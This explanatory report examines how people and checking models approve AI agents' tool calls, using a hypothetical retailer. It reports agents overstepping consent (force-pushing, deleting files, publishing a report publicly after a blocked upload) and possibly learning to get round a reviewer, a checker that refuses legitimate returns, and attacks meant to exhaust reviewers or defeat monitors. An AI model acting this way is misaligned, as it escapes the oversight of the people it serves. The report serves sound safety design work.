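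Switching from the shortest prompt to the best one would add about 23 minutes of reading across the retailer's 80 high-impact calls a day. The extra time is worthwhile if it halves the number of bad approvals. The result may not carry over fully, because wrong calls would be much rarer at the retailer.

### How attention fades

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered questions about how they handle permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

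Familiarity and deadlines led some interviewees to pay less attention to permission requests. One had worried about permissions at first but noticed that the requests were all similar, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another said that with three hours left to deliver something, "I'm not going to read anything".

In the survey, 76.6% also said they are more careful when checking requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. If people do what they say, this supports asking them to approve only high-impact calls.

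People may not catch them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily noticed faulty work when it failed a visible check, but when nothing visibly failed, they often missed the defect and still felt highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

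Past approvals are therefore a poor basis for a standing rule. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference. If supervisors have approved the last fifty customer-list exports, the retailer shouldn't conclude that they want exports to run without approval.

Each request also leaves reviewers less attention for the others. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending a reviewer 500 requests a day can be less safe than sending five, because the routine requests wear the reviewer down before the dangerous one arrives. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue. For example, a fraudster could send the retailer dozens of ordinary-looking claims for $110 to tire the supervisors before making a claim for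 $4,000.

### Override rate and response time

IMDA recommends auditing human oversight regularly and suggests two indicators. The override rate is how often people reject or modify the agent's actions, and a low rate may mean they are approving actions without properly checking them. The response time is how long people take to review an action, and a short time may mean they are tired or trust the agent too much. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ markedly from their colleagues'.

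A low override rate can also mean that the agent seldom makes mistakes. At the retailer, if one high-impact call in 1,000 is wrong, 80 requests a day will include a wrong one about every 12 or 13 days. In most weeks, a perfect supervisor and one who approved everything without reading would both have an override rate of zero. Comparing supervisors with one another wouldn't help if they were all careless.

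Response time is also ambiguous. An experienced supervisor may need only five seconds for a familiar kind of refund, and someone who takes five minutes may have been away from their desk. Changes in one person's response times are more informative. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest checking whether reviews get faster while the approval rate stays the same, and whether people take longer over more complex requests. They also propose tracking whether a reviewer looks for more information when the stakes are higher. The retailer could log whether supervisors open the courier's record before approving a large refund.

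Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that these measures have drawbacks. They are a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could reuse the data to judge people's performance. People also adapt to whatever their employer measures. A supervisor with a target for overrides could meet it by rejecting sound refunds, and one with a minimum review time could leave the window open and do something else.

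### Planted test requests

A more direct way to find out whether supervisors are reading is to send them some requests that they ought to reject. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted errors canaries. At the retailer, a test could work like this:

1. Someone outside the supervisors' team copies a real past request and changes one fact so that the right answer is no. For example, the courier's record might now show a signature from the customer.
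2. The application puts the request in the normal queue, in the normal format.
3. The enforcement point knows that the request is a test and will not run it, even if a supervisor approves it.
4. After the supervisor answers, the application reveals the test and the fact that should have decided it.

The results show how to interpret the override rate. If supervisors rarely reject the agent's real requests but catch 18 of 20 planted ones, the agent is probably behaving well. If they catch only 3 of 20, they are probably approving without reading. A supervisor could also catch every test by rejecting everything, so someone should check whether they were right to reject the real requests.

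Planting requests also produces evidence much faster than waiting for real mistakes. In a year of 250 working days, the retailer's supervisors would see 20,000 high-impact requests, of which about 20 would be wrong, and nobody would know which. One planted request a day provides 20 known cases in a month. If the team caught 16 of them, its true catch rate would probably be between 56% and 94%. That range is narrow enough to distinguish the team from Anthropic's testers, but too wide to distinguish an 80% catch rate from a 70% one, and 20 cases are too few to learn much about any individual supervisor.

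Airports have tested their screeners this way for years, using software that projects images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags. Many countries require it, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Screeners learn at once when they have caught a fictional weapon, and those whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training. Some of the images look artificial, which could make the system less effective. The retailer's tests could have the same problem, which is a reason to base them on real requests.

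The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, in the work of AI companies' own agents. The company would then count the flaws that both its automated monitors and its staff missed. According to the proposal, nobody has yet run or published a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

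Planted requests may also make reviewers more alert by making threats less rare. The evidence from visual search is mixed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports a benefit from scattering test targets among ordinary images. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted tests did no better than having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work that tried seven remedies, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also caused more false alarms. Planted requests are therefore a sounder way to measure review than to improve it. A good result may not last if the retailer stops the tests, because a supervisor who expects them may read more closely.

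### Rotation and role separation

Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing an agent's work gradually makes people worse at reviewing it. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. A supervisor who only approves refunds may forget how to investigate one.

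They recommend changing how organisations assign the work as well as improving the prompts. They suggest enforced breaks, splitting long or high-stakes reviewing across shifts, and rotating people between tasks, including doing the same task without AI. At the retailer, a supervisor could spend an hour on approvals and then handle some refund claims personally, which would rest their attention and keep up their skills.

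Role separation means that the person who approves a call should not benefit from its approval. A developer who uses a coding agent breaks this rule by default, because rejecting a command delays the developer's own work. A support manager with a target for closing complaints quickly would have a similar conflict, since refunds close complaints. The retailer could give the decision to someone in finance, provided that person knows enough about deliveries to spot a false claim and has no approval quota.

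Such arrangements have the advantage of not relying on tired people to notice that they are tired. A schedule can end a supervisor's turn after an hour, however alert the supervisor feels, and a missed test request can trigger a break or retraining.

Mitchell and colleagues argue against the view that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, they say, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. They agree that better explanations and logs help, but argue that these won't solve the problem because no interface can fix a reviewer's exhaustion or lack of expertise.

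The position paper includes no trial of rotation or role separation among people who approve agents' calls. Anthropic's results suggest that rotation alone would achieve little, because testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in their sessions. After 50 requests, they caught about 5%. If four supervisors shared the retailer's 80 daily requests, each would answer 20, well short of 50, but would probably still miss most of the dangerous calls.

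## How can approvals be kept from becoming a bottleneck?

Customers have to wait when approval requests arrive faster than anyone can answer them. A supervisor may also answer every request promptly without reading it, which avoids delays but means the approval step no longer protects anything. Some remedies help with both problems, but others shorten the queue and leave the supervisor just as tired.

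### How long requests wait

Suppose one supervisor is on duty, and a proper review, which includes opening the order and the courier's record, takes two minutes on average. The supervisor can then handle 30 requests an hour. The simplest model of a queue gives the mean time from request to answer, including the review itself:

mean time = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

If both rates are per hour, the answer is in hours. The formula assumes a single reviewer who answers requests in order and never takes a break. It also assumes that requests arrive at random around a steady average, however long the queue is, and that review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few long ones.

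| What the gate holds | Requests an hour | Share of the supervisor's time | Mean time to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,200 calls | 150 | 500% | The queue never clears |
| The 224 writes | 28 | 93% | 30 minutes |
| The 80 high-impact calls | 10 | 33% | 3 minutes |

If the gate held every call for approval, the backlog would grow by 120 requests an hour. In practice, the agents would stall and customers would have to wait. Cutting the mean wait to about three minutes would take six supervisors, and most of the calls they approved would be order searches and other reads.

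If only writes need approval, the supervisor has just enough time to review them, but requests still take 30 minutes on average to be answered. More than a third would take longer than that, and the retailer's requests expire if they are unanswered after 30 minutes. The four daily exports of the customer list would also go through without review, because they are reads.

Queues lengthen sharply as a reviewer approaches full capacity. An increase from 10 to 20 requests an hour doubles the mean time to a decision from three minutes to six, but an increase from 20 to 28 multiplies it by five, to 30 minutes. If writes then rose by a tenth, requests would exceed the reviewer's capacity and the queue would keep growing.

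The 30-minute figure depends on the assumptions and would fall to 16 minutes if every review took exactly two minutes. It is also a long-run average that the queue would take days to reach, so delays would be shorter if the supervisor started each morning with an empty queue.

Waiting is fairly easy to reduce by paying for more supervisors. A second one working from the same queue would cut the wait from 30 minutes to less than three. But a single supervisor who skimmed each request in 30 seconds could answer all the writes even faster, in a mean time of about 40 seconds, and a manager who looked only at waiting times would mistakenly think the gate was working well.

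### How attention runs out

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Emre Turan models a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of requests, n, passes a capacity, C, and then gets worse with each request:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is perfect for the first 25 requests, loses two percentage points with each later request, and stays at 20% from the 65th request on.

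Turan combined this imaginary reviewer with 125 actions that a coding agent might take, chosen to be hard to judge and labelled by hand. Fixed rules and a language model scored each action's risk from 0 to 100. Actions that scored below a threshold ran immediately, and the rest went to the reviewer. A dangerous action could get through because its score was too low or because the tired reviewer approved it. Turan tried different thresholds to see which let the least danger through.

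| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through when the reviewer saw everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At all three capacities, sending every request for review was less safe than holding some back. Turan notes that this result comes from modelling, without human reviewers, and follows largely from the assumption that reviewers tire. Turan proposes a human study to measure how reviewers actually tire.

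The retailer shouldn't copy the 64%, because about two-thirds of Turan's actions needed approval or should never run, compared with 80 high-impact calls in 1,200 at the retailer. The labels are also debatable. When Turan had a language model play different reviewers, the cautious one judged 45 of the actions safe and the pragmatic one judged 87 safe.

The model's reviewer starts out perfect, which overstates how well people review commands, since Anthropic's testers approved most dangerous ones even early in a session. The model also understates people's performance after a break, because its reviewer never recovers.

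Still, the formula can illustrate how a supervisor's workload affects the share of wrong calls caught. With a capacity of 25 and wrong calls spread evenly through the day, a supervisor who reviewed all 224 writes would catch 36% of the wrong ones. A supervisor who reviewed only the 80 high-impact calls would catch about 65%, and two supervisors who reviewed 40 each would catch 94%.

Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones to wear the reviewer down. Under a policy that sent 88% of routine actions for review, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. Under a policy that sent 26%, it never succeeded until the attacker had added about 100. By 250, it succeeded about 80% of the time under both policies. Sending fewer routine actions for review forces the attacker to add more harmless ones but does not prevent the attack, so the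 retailer would also want to limit how many refund requests one customer can trigger.

### What IT departments do about routine changes

Long before they had agents, companies had to decide which changes to their computer systems needed approval. ServiceNow's *Change types* describes the three types of change in ITIL, a widely used set of practices for IT departments. A standard change is common and low-risk, follows a set procedure and has a history of success. The organisation approves it once, in advance, and can keep it as a template in a catalogue. An emergency change skips review by colleagues and goes straight to a change advisory board, a committee that authorises changes. Any other change is a normal change, which needs two levels of approval.

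AWS's *Change enablement in the cloud* recommends making more changes standard, because too many normal changes overload the process, causing delays and leading people to miss important details. For a change to be standard, AWS wants automated testing and a plan for backing out if it fails.

A small refund is the retailer's version of a standard change, but a technician follows written steps, while an agent chooses new arguments each time, possibly under a fraudster's influence. The retailer can approve a class of calls in advance only if ordinary code can check that each call belongs to the class. Evidence that such calls have succeeded should come from audits of how they turned out, not from past approvals.

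Dayos, a Singapore automation company in one of IMDA's case studies, does something similar with an agent that handles its internal IT requests. The company scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. Engineers handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes, without the agent. The case study shows that the arrangement is workable, but it doesn't show how safe it is because it gives no error rates.

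Research on software releases suggests that more approval may not mean fewer failures. In the survey of people who work in software delivery reported in DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* (2019), those whose organisations required a board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. DORA found no evidence that this kind of approval was associated with fewer failed changes, but found that more approvals were associated with slower, larger and less frequent releases, which tend to be riskier.

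A survey like this can't establish that approvals caused the low performance. DORA notes that organisations often add approvals after releases go wrong, so some low performers may have had heavy approval because they were already failing.

DORA prefers review by a colleague on the same team, plus automated limits that apply even if the colleague approves. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* warns that people far from the work may not understand what a change would do. It also warns against putting all changes through the same process, because reviewers then can't concentrate on the risky ones.

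*Implementing Technology Change* (2021), a report by the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, covers more than a million changes that financial firms made in 2019. Advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected none all year. Yet 3.8% of major changes caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes.

That doesn't prove the boards were useless. Major changes are more complex, so more might have failed without a board, and even a perfect board would have approved about 96% of them. The rest of the FCA's evidence is mixed too. Firms with smaller, more frequent releases did better, but so did firms whose governance arrangements had been in place longer. Firms that relied more on DevOps, where development and operations teams work closely together, had slightly more failures, though the sample was too small to be conclusive.

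This research suggests that the retailer should be wary of adding another layer of approval after every bad refund, although the research was about software releases and none of it involved agents.

### Narrower tools

Of the retailer's 80 high-impact calls, 24 are emails that have an attachment or go to someone other than the customer who wrote. Suppose 16 of these send customers their own invoice or returns label. The enforcement point has to hold them because send_email lets the agent choose any file and any recipient.

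The retailer could add a narrower tool, send_order_document, that accepts only an order number and a document type. The application would check that the order belongs to the verified customer, then find the file and the address itself. The agent could not attach the customer list or write to a stranger, so these calls could run without waiting for approval, eliminating 16 approval requests a day.

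The new tool needs its own registry entry, owner and review, and a bug in how it looks up addresses could affect every email it sends. The gate also has to stay on send_email, or the agent could use that broader tool to get around the narrow one. Coding agents have had a similar problem. In 77 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, a contributing cause was that restrictions on an agent's file tools did not cover its shell, which can run almost any command. An agent that couldn't delete a file with its file tools could still delete it with a shell command.

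### Drafts, delays and undo

If a wrong call is easy to reverse, the retailer can let it run and check it afterwards. In the simplest version, the agent writes a draft that an employee reads and sends. This removes the approval request but saves little work, because reading a draft properly takes about as long as reviewing a request.

Delayed sending takes less of people's time than approving each reply. The application could hold each reply for ten minutes and then send it unless someone cancels. But a reply that nobody checks in that time still goes out. The delay is a reasonable extra precaution for routine replies that would otherwise be sent immediately, but it is not a substitute for approval when an email could expose other customers' data.

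Making deleted records recoverable for 30 days, as suggested earlier, would remove six approval requests a day, but customers who had asked the retailer to erase their data might object to the wait. The change would also help only if staff noticed a wrong deletion within that period. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether users noticed the problem, 83% noticed at once, 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% involved irreparable harm.

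Zhong and colleagues built a system called YoloFS that makes an agent's changes to files reversible by default. It works like this:

1. The agent runs commands without asking, but YoloFS keeps its changes separate from the real files.
2. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can go back if something went wrong.
3. If a command tries to read something sensitive, such as a password file, YoloFS blocks it until the user decides, because nobody can undo a leak.
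4. At the end, the user reviews all the changes together and accepts or discards them. The agent can't accept its own changes.

On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it, and users had to respond less often. In 11 other tasks, a command had a harmful side effect that the agent wasn't told about. The agents noticed and reversed it in eight. In the other three, the change looked to the agent like part of the job, so the user had to catch it in the final review.

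YoloFS only covers files. The retailer could stage changes to its own customer records in the same way, but restoring a snapshot can't reverse a refund that has already reached a customer's bank.

### Higher thresholds

The retailer holds 46 refunds a day for approval because they take a customer's 30-day total above $100. Suppose 24 of these leave the total at $150 or less and pay out $125 on average. Raising the threshold to $150 would remove those 24 requests.

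Whether this is wise depends on how many of the 24 are wrong. A two-minute review costs $1 of a supervisor's time at $30 an hour, plus the 75 cents assumed earlier for the delay. If the supervisor catches 80% of wrong refunds, reviewing $125 refunds saves money only if more than one in 57 is wrong. If one in 100 is wrong, the retailer would lose about $24 a day in refunds that a supervisor would have stopped, but save $42 a day in review and delay costs.

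The error rate may rise, because fraudsters can discover a threshold and claim just below it. The running total stops one customer from doing this repeatedly, but not someone who opens a new account for each claim. The retailer could audit a random one in 20 of the refunds that now run without approval, or about four a day. Auditing after payment wouldn't delay refunds, and it would show whether claims had started to cluster at $149.

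### Approving a batch or a plan

One decision can sometimes cover many calls. Suppose a courier confirms that it lost a van carrying 25 of the retailer's parcels. The supervisor could check the courier's notice once and approve all 25 refunds from a single list.

A supervisor is more likely to miss a bad refund in a batch, since few people read the nineteenth line as closely as the first. Code should compare every order with the courier's list before the supervisor sees the batch, and send any that don't match as separate requests. The approval should cover only the refunds in the batch, so that any added later need a new one. A batch also saves less time than the drop in requests suggests, because the supervisor still has to look at 25 amounts.

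Batch approval suits calls that share a reason. When a task involves different calls that depend on one another, the supervisor can approve the agent's plan before it starts. People seem to scrutinise plans, since users of Claude Code reject them far more often than permission prompts. But the agent writes the plan before it has looked anything up, and a step like "Refund the customer if the parcel is lost" leaves out the amount and what counts as lost. The retailer should attach limits to the approval, such as one order and at most $180, and have the enforcement point hold any call that exceeds them.

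A long plan may also need a checkpoint in the middle. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming an agent's work at intermediate points to confirming it only at the end, though this doesn't mean they caught more mistakes.

Salerno and colleagues also recommend letting people reject either a single action or a whole approach. If a supervisor rejects a $180 refund because the amount is wrong, the agent can submit a corrected request. If the customer isn't entitled to any refund, a second button could reject every refund on that order, so the supervisor doesn't have to review repeated attempts.

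### Permissions that run out

A supervisor who expects several similar requests could approve them all in advance. IMDA recommends that an agent's permissions be narrow, non-transferable and limited to a period or session, and that people not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. At the retailer, a supervisor might let the agent send up to ten emails to one courier's claims desk before 5 pm. One approval could then replace ten, but an attacker who hijacked the agent that afternoon could send any emails remaining in the allowance.

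Users can easily grant an agent too much permission. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asks the coding agent Codex to replace one word in one file. The prompt includes an option to stop further requests for approval of "sed -i", a command that can edit any file the user can edit. YoloFS attaches permissions to files instead of to commands, so the user can allow changes to one file, whatever command makes them, and can withdraw that permission while the agent is still working.

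These permissions are short-lived standing rules, and Yan's experiment found that people use standing rules poorly. The retailer could offer supervisors a few ready-made permissions with low limits, so that they don't have to write rules when they are busy.

### Who gets the request

The fastest reviewer is often the person who already knows the facts. The retailer could send refund requests to finance, and exports and deletions to whoever is responsible for customer data. That person would know whether the marketing team had asked for a list, while a support supervisor might spend ten minutes finding out. AWS similarly says that if a company isolates each software system so that a bad change can't spread, the system's owner can approve changes to it without a central board.

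An owner who gets four requests a day has time to consider each one but may be in a meeting when it arrives, so each kind of request needs a deputy and a deadline. For example, a request could pass to the deputy after ten minutes and expire after 30. In the queue model, with one supervisor and ten requests an hour, only about one request in 28 would take longer than ten minutes. If a much larger share reaches the deputy, that suggests the owner isn't answering.

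Some requests can't wait ten minutes, but a faster queue for urgent ones may fill up. Emergency changes made up 3–5% of all changes in the FCA's review, but nearly 20% at some firms. The FCA links this to old systems that break more often, rather than to people abusing the label. But an agent might describe every request as urgent because every customer says theirs is. The retailer should decide urgency from its own records, for example by moving a request up the queue when an order is about to ship. DORA suggests making the normal process fast enough for emergencies too, and measuring how long changes wait for approval.

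### Working while a request waits

The gate described earlier stops the agent until the supervisor decides. That is the safest design, but the agent may have other work that doesn't depend on the decision. While J. Martin's refund is awaiting approval, the agent could answer J. Martin's question about a different order.

Letting an agent keep working while it waits for approval makes the delay less disruptive, but the supervisor still has just as many requests to review. It may even increase the number, because the agent can make new requests while earlier ones are pending.

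The application also has to tell the agent that the decision is still open, which it can do by returning "pending" as the result of the refund call. Otherwise the agent might tell J. Martin that the money is on its way, then close the complaint. The enforcement point can also refuse calls that depend on the refund, such as closing the complaint, until the supervisor has decided. If the agent works ahead assuming approval, a rejection means undoing that work too.

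### The queue after two remedies

The narrower email tool would remove 16 requests a day, and the higher refund threshold would remove 24. If the retailer adopts both, 40 requests a day remain: 22 refunds, eight emails, six deletions and four exports. The last row of the table uses Turan's formula with a capacity of 25.

| One supervisor on duty | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Requests an hour | 10 | 5 |
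| Mean time to an answer | 3 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| Mean time when requests double | 6 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Time spent on reviews each day | 160 minutes | 80 minutes |
| Share of wrong calls caught, among those reviewed | 65% | 94% |

The remedies barely change waits on an ordinary day, because the queue was already short. They mostly benefit the supervisor's attention, though the real improvement could be much smaller than the formula's estimate.

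The retailer could also use the 80 minutes it saves to read requests more closely. If the supervisor spent four minutes on each request instead of two, the mean time to an answer would rise to six minutes, and fewer than one request in 100 would take longer than the 30-minute limit.

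## Can a model take over some of the approvals?

A second language model can check a tool call in seconds, without the fatigue that affects human reviewers. In coding agents, Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review already use a model to decide most of the requests that used to go to the user. In published tests, auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than people clicking through prompts. It still misses some, and nearly all the evidence comes from coding.

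### How auto mode handles a call

When Claude Code's agent emits a tool call in auto mode, the software works through these steps, as Anthropic describes them:

1. It applies the user's own rules. It sets aside any rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run, such as one that allows every Python command.
2. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches, run at once.
3. Edits to files inside the project also run at once, because the user can review and reverse them later.
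4. Everything else goes to a checking model, including shell commands, web fetches and calls to outside tools. The model first acts as a fast filter. It answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
5. If the filter says to block, the model examines the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.
6. If the answer is still to block, the agent gets the reason and can look for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

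Web fetches go to the checking model even though they only read, which fits the earlier finding that a fetch can leak data. Anthropic's current documentation also describes a prompt the first time the agent reads a file outside the project. Organisations can reserve some decisions for people by setting a connected app's tool to "ask", which normally sends the request straight to a person, bypassing the checking model. If the check runs on Anthropic's server and returns no verdict, Claude Code refuses the call.

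Auto mode was still optional for enterprise customers in August 2026, but according to Anthropic's release notes for 28 September, it is now the default for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, unless someone has configured another mode. Administrators can turn it off. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law still start in manual mode.

### What the checking model sees

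The checking model receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's file of standing instructions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier calls.

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the checker to make a bad decision. An agent about to delete a colleague's files might write that the files are its own, and a checker that read this might believe it. Planted instructions usually arrive in tool results, so withholding those too keeps most injected text away from the checker. A separate scan looks for injections in the results and warns the agent about them.

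Anthropic also tested the checker with other combinations of inputs. It was worse at detecting overeager actions when it was given the explanations and results. With only the tool calls, it missed the least but blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

The drawback of withholding the results is that the checker can't always tell whether the agent looked up an ID or invented it. This happens, for example, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID. At the retailer, a checker without the results could not tell whether an order number came from the order system.

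### The first results

Anthropic's first published tests measured the fast filter alone and then both stages together.

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses among 52 real overreaching actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses among 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it more than doubles the misses. It examines only calls that the filter flagged for blocking, so it can only let more through. The 17% is also imprecise because it is based on 52 cases, and the true figure could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

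In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but interpreted the user's consent too broadly. For example, a user says "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed change to some code, and the agent tries to force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history. The user never agreed to that overwrite. In other cases, the user had approved one similar action earlier, and the model treated that as permission for the next. Anthropic tried rewording the model's instructions but found no wording that helped more than it hurt.

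A checker at the retailer could make the same mistake. If J. Martin writes "please sort out my account", the checker might accept that as consent to delete the record.

Under the rules Anthropic now documents, a user consenting to a dangerous action must name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite. "You can force-push" is not enough, and an approval normally covers one action. A user can also forbid actions in conversation, for instance by writing "don't push". But the checker rereads these limits from the conversation each time, so they can be lost when software summarises a long session, as Summer Yue believes happened to her instruction. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

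Shavit's plan-based audit has a similar second stage, in which a reasoning model re-examines only the flagged calls. This model doesn't see tool results either, and it is told that an attacker may have supplied a call's arguments. It released 22–25% of the flagged harmless calls and none of the flagged harmful ones (226 to 242, depending on the set-up). In one set-up, this cut the share of harmless tasks with a flagged call from 27.6% to 21.1%, and each check took about 3.6 seconds.

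That looks better than auto mode's tradeoff, but the tests differ. The harmful calls in Shavit's test came from planted instructions unrelated to the user's request. An overeager action is harder to judge because it serves the request. The attacks also came from old logs, and nobody had designed them to fool the second model.

### The August comparison

In the experiment with 1,053 paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89%, while the testers refused 13.6%. According to Anthropic, the testers' refusal rate fell in longer sessions, but auto mode's block rate did not.

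The testers caught few of the commands that the model missed. Auto mode let 116 commands through, and the testers stopped only six of those, so using both checks would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943. A tired reviewer adds almost nothing, though a careful one who knew the system might do much better than these testers.

The August commands were clearly dangerous, while the 52 earlier actions were real cases of an agent going too far while trying to help. The difference between the earlier 83% and the 89% therefore doesn't show that auto mode improved by six points.

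Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

These rates cover only sessions that the safety systems flagged as suspicious, so they don't apply to ordinary sessions. The flagging can also distort the comparison between modes. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, six of them seriously harmful. The safety systems may flag more sessions in auto mode because blocked attempts also look suspicious. If they flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all six harmful ones in each mode, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Auto mode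 would look more than twice as safe, although the harm was equal. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so this remains possible.

Users also chose their own mode, and people who approve commands by hand may be doing riskier work. The sample included only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Because a model did the grading, it may have missed the same kinds of harm as the checking model.

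Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested auto mode by writing attacks to get past it, and Anthropic strengthened the checker in response. The checker then did better against a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, though some still succeeded.

### Codex and Cursor

OpenAI's coding agent Codex works inside a sandbox, which sets fixed limits on the files and networks it can use. Most actions inside the sandbox run without approval, but Codex has to ask before going beyond those limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that a separate reviewing agent can answer these requests instead of the user. The sandbox and the rules about when to ask stay the same.

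OpenAI reports that sessions with a reviewer model stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval. The reviewer approves around 99% of the actions it sees. Like the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts, that figure alone doesn't show how careful the reviewer is.

Each rejection includes a reason, and in OpenAI's internal use the agent then finds an acceptable way to proceed more than half the time. The agent could also learn from this feedback how to get around the reviewer. OpenAI watches for such attempts and stops the run after repeated denials.

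To measure convenience, OpenAI compared the reviewer's decisions with requests that users had approved in March 2026. This comparison measures how often the reviewer hinders users, but not whether they were right to approve the requests. To measure safety, OpenAI used partly synthetic data because its own traffic contained too few dangerous actions to test on.

The code editor Cursor has a similar feature, and Cursor reports that about 7% of chats using it interrupt the user at least once.

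Willison remains unconvinced by AI-based protections against prompt injection because they can give different answers to the same question. He would rather have a sandbox that sets fixed limits on files and network connections. Codex has both an AI reviewer and a sandbox. The sandbox's limits hold unless someone approves an exception, so it won't stop an action that the reviewer wrongly allows to exceed them. Claude Code users can also combine auto mode with a sandbox.

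### A checker that looks for a way back

Instead of asking a model whether a call seems safe, software can work out whether anyone could undo it. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe a checker that does this without using a language model at the moment of decision:

1. Beforehand, a person writes down how each write tool can be undone. Another tool might reverse it exactly, reverse it under certain conditions, or partly make up for it. Some tools have no remedy.
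2. When the agent proposes a call, the checker reads the current state of the database and looks for a sequence of tools that would undo the call.
3. It scores every step in that sequence from 0 to 1. An exact reversal can score 1. A partial remedy loses points for whatever it can't restore, such as a cancellation fee. A step that is irreversible or has an outside effect scores 0.
4. The sequence gets the score of its weakest step. If the score is below 0.80, or no sequence exists, the checker refuses the call.

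Every refusal therefore has a reason a person can inspect, which is harder to get from a model's judgement. But the checker relies on the written tool descriptions, so if someone forgets to record that a tool sends an email, the checker may approve a call that nobody can undo.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six mostly small models on simulated customer-service tasks. They attempted 150 runs for each model in each field. The task score ranges from 0 to 1.

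| Field | Models that scored higher with POLAR | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4 of 6 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Retail | 1 of 6 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Telecom | 3 of 6 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The gains were largest for weaker models on airline tasks, where the checker mostly refused cancellations and changes to bookings. The two strongest models did worse with the checker on most tasks. In retail, it most often refused returns and exchanges. These can be legitimate requests, and Kang and colleagues think refusing them may explain the lower retail scores.

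Task scores don't measure prevented harm, and nobody labelled the refused calls as harmful or harmless. It isn't clear that searching for a way to undo a call helped at all. In one airline test, Kang and colleagues removed nearly all of those options, so the checker refused almost every write. The task score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version.

The retailer's agent cannot undo a refund, an email or a permanent deletion, so POLAR would refuse 184 of the 224 daily writes and allow only the drafts. Reversibility is a good reason to let a call run, but a call shouldn't be refused just because it can't be undone. With a refund, for example, somebody still has to decide whether the customer is owed the money.

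### Arguments for and against a model approver

The best argument for using a model is that people often stop reading the calls they approve. A model can also check calls that nobody would pay a person to review. In one case Anthropic describes, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the second attempt, which someone approving commands late in a long session could easily have mistaken for a retry of the first.

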